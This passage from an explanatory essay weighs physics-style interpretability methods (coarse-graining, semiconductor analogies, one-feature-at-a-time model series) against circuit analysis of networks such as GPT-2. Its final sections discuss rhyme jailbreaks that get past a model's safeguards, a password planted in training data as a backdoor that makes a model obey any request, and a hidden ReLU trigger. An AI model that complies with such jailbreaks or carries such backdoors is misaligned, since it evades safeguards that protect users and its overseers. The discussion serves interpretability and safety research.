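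Greenspan and colleagues say their approach could fail if they choose the wrong scale or cutoff, or if a network has features that physicists call "dangerously irrelevant", which shrink during coarse-graining but still affect large-scale behaviour. They also say that guarantees proved for idealized networks may weaken in real ones.

### Data without a simple law

A physicist who measures one electron's charge can use that value for every other electron. The facts in a language model's training text don't follow from one another in this way, as Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example showed.

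Roberts answers that the data must have some structure, or nothing could learn from them. There are 512 possible black-and-white images of nine pixels, and about 10¹⁵⁴ ways to sort them into two classes. If every way were equally likely, knowing the class of 500 images would reveal nothing about the other 12. Networks do well on images they haven't seen, so the real classes must follow regularities.

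But the data may contain a great many regularities. Theorists of wide networks avoid this problem by measuring the data's structure instead of explaining it. One exponent describes how fast the strengths of the modes fall, and another describes how much of each mode the target contains. Two numbers can be enough to predict the loss, but not to describe what a model has learned about balloons. To find that out, researchers need either to examine the model or to train it on artificial data whose structure they know, as Greenspan and colleagues recommend.

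### A tiger and a semiconductor

Training keeps changes that reduce the loss, much as evolution keeps changes that help animals survive and reproduce. As a result, different parts of a network can come to perform different functions. A physicist loses little by treating the atoms in a magnet as interchangeable, because they have no such functions.

A commenter on *Renormalization Redux* imagined having chemical measurements from every point in a tiger's body over time. They asked whether the method could get beyond the tiger's overall thermodynamics to its cells and tissues, and then "put the tiger back together". The commenter wasn't sure that any existing interpretability method would get far with this.

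Vaintrob replied that physics has worked well for semiconductors, though not for animals such as tigers. A semiconductor can be a regular crystal with scattered impurities. Physicists treat the crystal as a background, describe the few nearest impurities individually, and average over the rest. Vaintrob hopes to explain a network's behaviour similarly, using a few specific circuits and a simplified background that represents all the others.

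Wang and colleagues tested their GPT-2 circuit by holding the other heads at their average outputs, which resembles a crude version of this. The circuit's score depended heavily on the method of ablation, so a fixed average is a poor stand-in for the other heads. Vaintrob suggests that researchers should at least model the correlations in what their explanation leaves out, instead of only measuring how large the omitted part is.

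The comparison with semiconductors has two weaknesses. First, physicists can tell which impurities are nearby because a crystal has distances, but a network has no obvious equivalent. Second, impurities don't usually take over one another's function, whereas GPT-2's backup name movers do when an experiment disables the main ones. A component can therefore be part of the background in the intact network and become essential during an experiment.

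### Why networks are easier to study than matter

In other respects, networks are much easier to study than matter. Liu (2026) argues in *What's the difference* that researchers know all of a network's basic parts and the rules by which they change, while physicists still can't be sure that their smallest known particles are the smallest there are. Researchers can also record every weight and neuron throughout training. A network is a closed system, so its large-scale behaviour must have some explanation in terms of its parts, even if it is useless to a person.

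Researchers can change all of these things too, including the data. The experimenters who studied induction heads could train the same model again on text with less repetition, whereas astronomers can't rerun the formation of the solar system with less iron. Neuroscientists also have less control because, as a commenter on *Is AI Physical?* points out, they don't know the strengths of a brain's connections and often can't intervene on them.

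These advantages make it easier to collect evidence, but they don't determine which description to use. Jonas and Kording had complete access to a microprocessor and still couldn't recover the engineers' account of it. Liu recognizes that neurons and weights are well defined but circuits and modules aren't, and admits to having no idea yet how to find simple, useful connections between levels.

Some people doubt that small models reveal anything about large ones. Liu replies that a phenomenon from a small model may become stronger in a large one, fade, or turn into something else. Sceptics concentrate on the cases where it fades, while Liu is betting on the other two. Induction heads' contribution to few-shot learning, for example, fades in larger models. The circles from modular addition may have turned into the helices that language models use for ordinary numbers. But it is easy to call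 one phenomenon a transformed version of another after seeing both, so the claim needs evidence that connects them.

### Changing one feature at a time

Liu's series of intermediate models, which changes one feature at a time, can provide such evidence. If a behaviour is present at one end of the series and absent at the other, it must disappear at some step, and the researcher can examine the single feature that changed there. Features can also be varied gradually, as in the experiments that increased attention until the "clock" method of addition replaced the "pizza" method.

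Researchers can start with a simple dataset and make it more complex, or start with real data and simplify it. Liu describes a project in which a complex model behaved strangely on real data. A student built a simple dataset, but the model behaved differently on it, and making the dataset more complicated didn't help. The team then realized that they could simplify the real data by adjusting one of its properties.

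The main weakness of this method is that features can interact. Suppose a toy and its target differ in depth, optimizer, data and the presence of MLPs. Changing one feature at a time gives a path of five models, including the toy and the target, but there are 16 possible combinations and 24 orders in which to make the changes. If the MLPs matter only in deep networks, adding them first will seem to have no effect, and the researcher may later attribute to depth alone a difference that requires both. Testing all 16 combinations would reveal the interaction, and Kalra and Barkeshli ran this kind of test for four differences between training recipes. With ten differences there would be 1,024 combinations, and those closest to the real model would take the most compute to train.

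### Universal laws and rare failures

The August 2025 post *Interpretability through two lenses* compares circuit research to biology and argues for an approach more like physics. It credits the biological approach with useful results, such as finding the sources of some errors and steering models' behaviour. But researchers have to add extra networks that produce millions of features, which can combine into an astronomical number of circuits. The post proposes looking for simple principles that hold across models, perhaps an equivalent of the second law of thermodynamics.

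The post cites as evidence for such principles studies in which different networks follow similar paths during training and arrive at representations that researchers can align with one another. Researchers disagree about how far this convergence extends. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that brains and artificial networks share some representations, but argues that systematic differences between perceptual systems contradict the strong claim that all such systems converge on the same representation.

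One commenter on *Interpretability through two lenses* objected that safety failures may lie in the details that this approach averages away. If a one-sentence rhyme can get past a leading model's safeguards, the commenter argued, a single number that summarizes millions of weights won't reveal the problem. The commenter also thought a variable is valuable only if it lets people steer the model easily and predictably. The author replied that the "second law" only illustrated a guiding principle, like the impossibility of perpetual motion, and that features and circuits are still useful. The post is persuasive about the need for simpler descriptions, but this reply doesn't address rare failures.

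The commenter is right about averages. Correcting a failure that occurs on one prompt in a million raises a model's success rate by 0.0001 percentage points, too little to notice. But a rare failure can have a general cause. The sparse network that averages brackets to close Python lists fails on long nested ones. These failures are rare if such lists are rare, but one variable, the average, explains them all.

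Other failures have no such cause. Suppose someone plants a password in the training data that makes a model obey any request. A general theory of learning might predict how many times the password has to appear before the model learns it, but not what the password is. The model's behaviour on ordinary prompts might give no sign that a password exists.

Researchers could find out which kind of failure the rhyme is by checking whether all the rhymes that work weaken the model's activation along the direction that controls refusal, and whether restoring that activation brings the refusals back. If both are true, one coarse variable explains many rhymes, and monitoring it might catch new ones. If the model complies even though the activation is normal, or if each rhyme works through a different mechanism, researchers will have to trace the individual circuits. A partial recovery of refusals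 would be harder to interpret, because other structures may also represent refusal.

Physicists also measure how strongly a system responds to small changes, which can reveal more than an average. Greenspan and colleagues cite research that measures how each component of a language model responds to slight changes in the data. A strong response could show where a narrow change would have a large effect, but a weak response doesn't rule out a large effect from a bigger change. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 5) doesn't respond to small changes around x = 1, but a trigger that raises x to 6 will switch it on.
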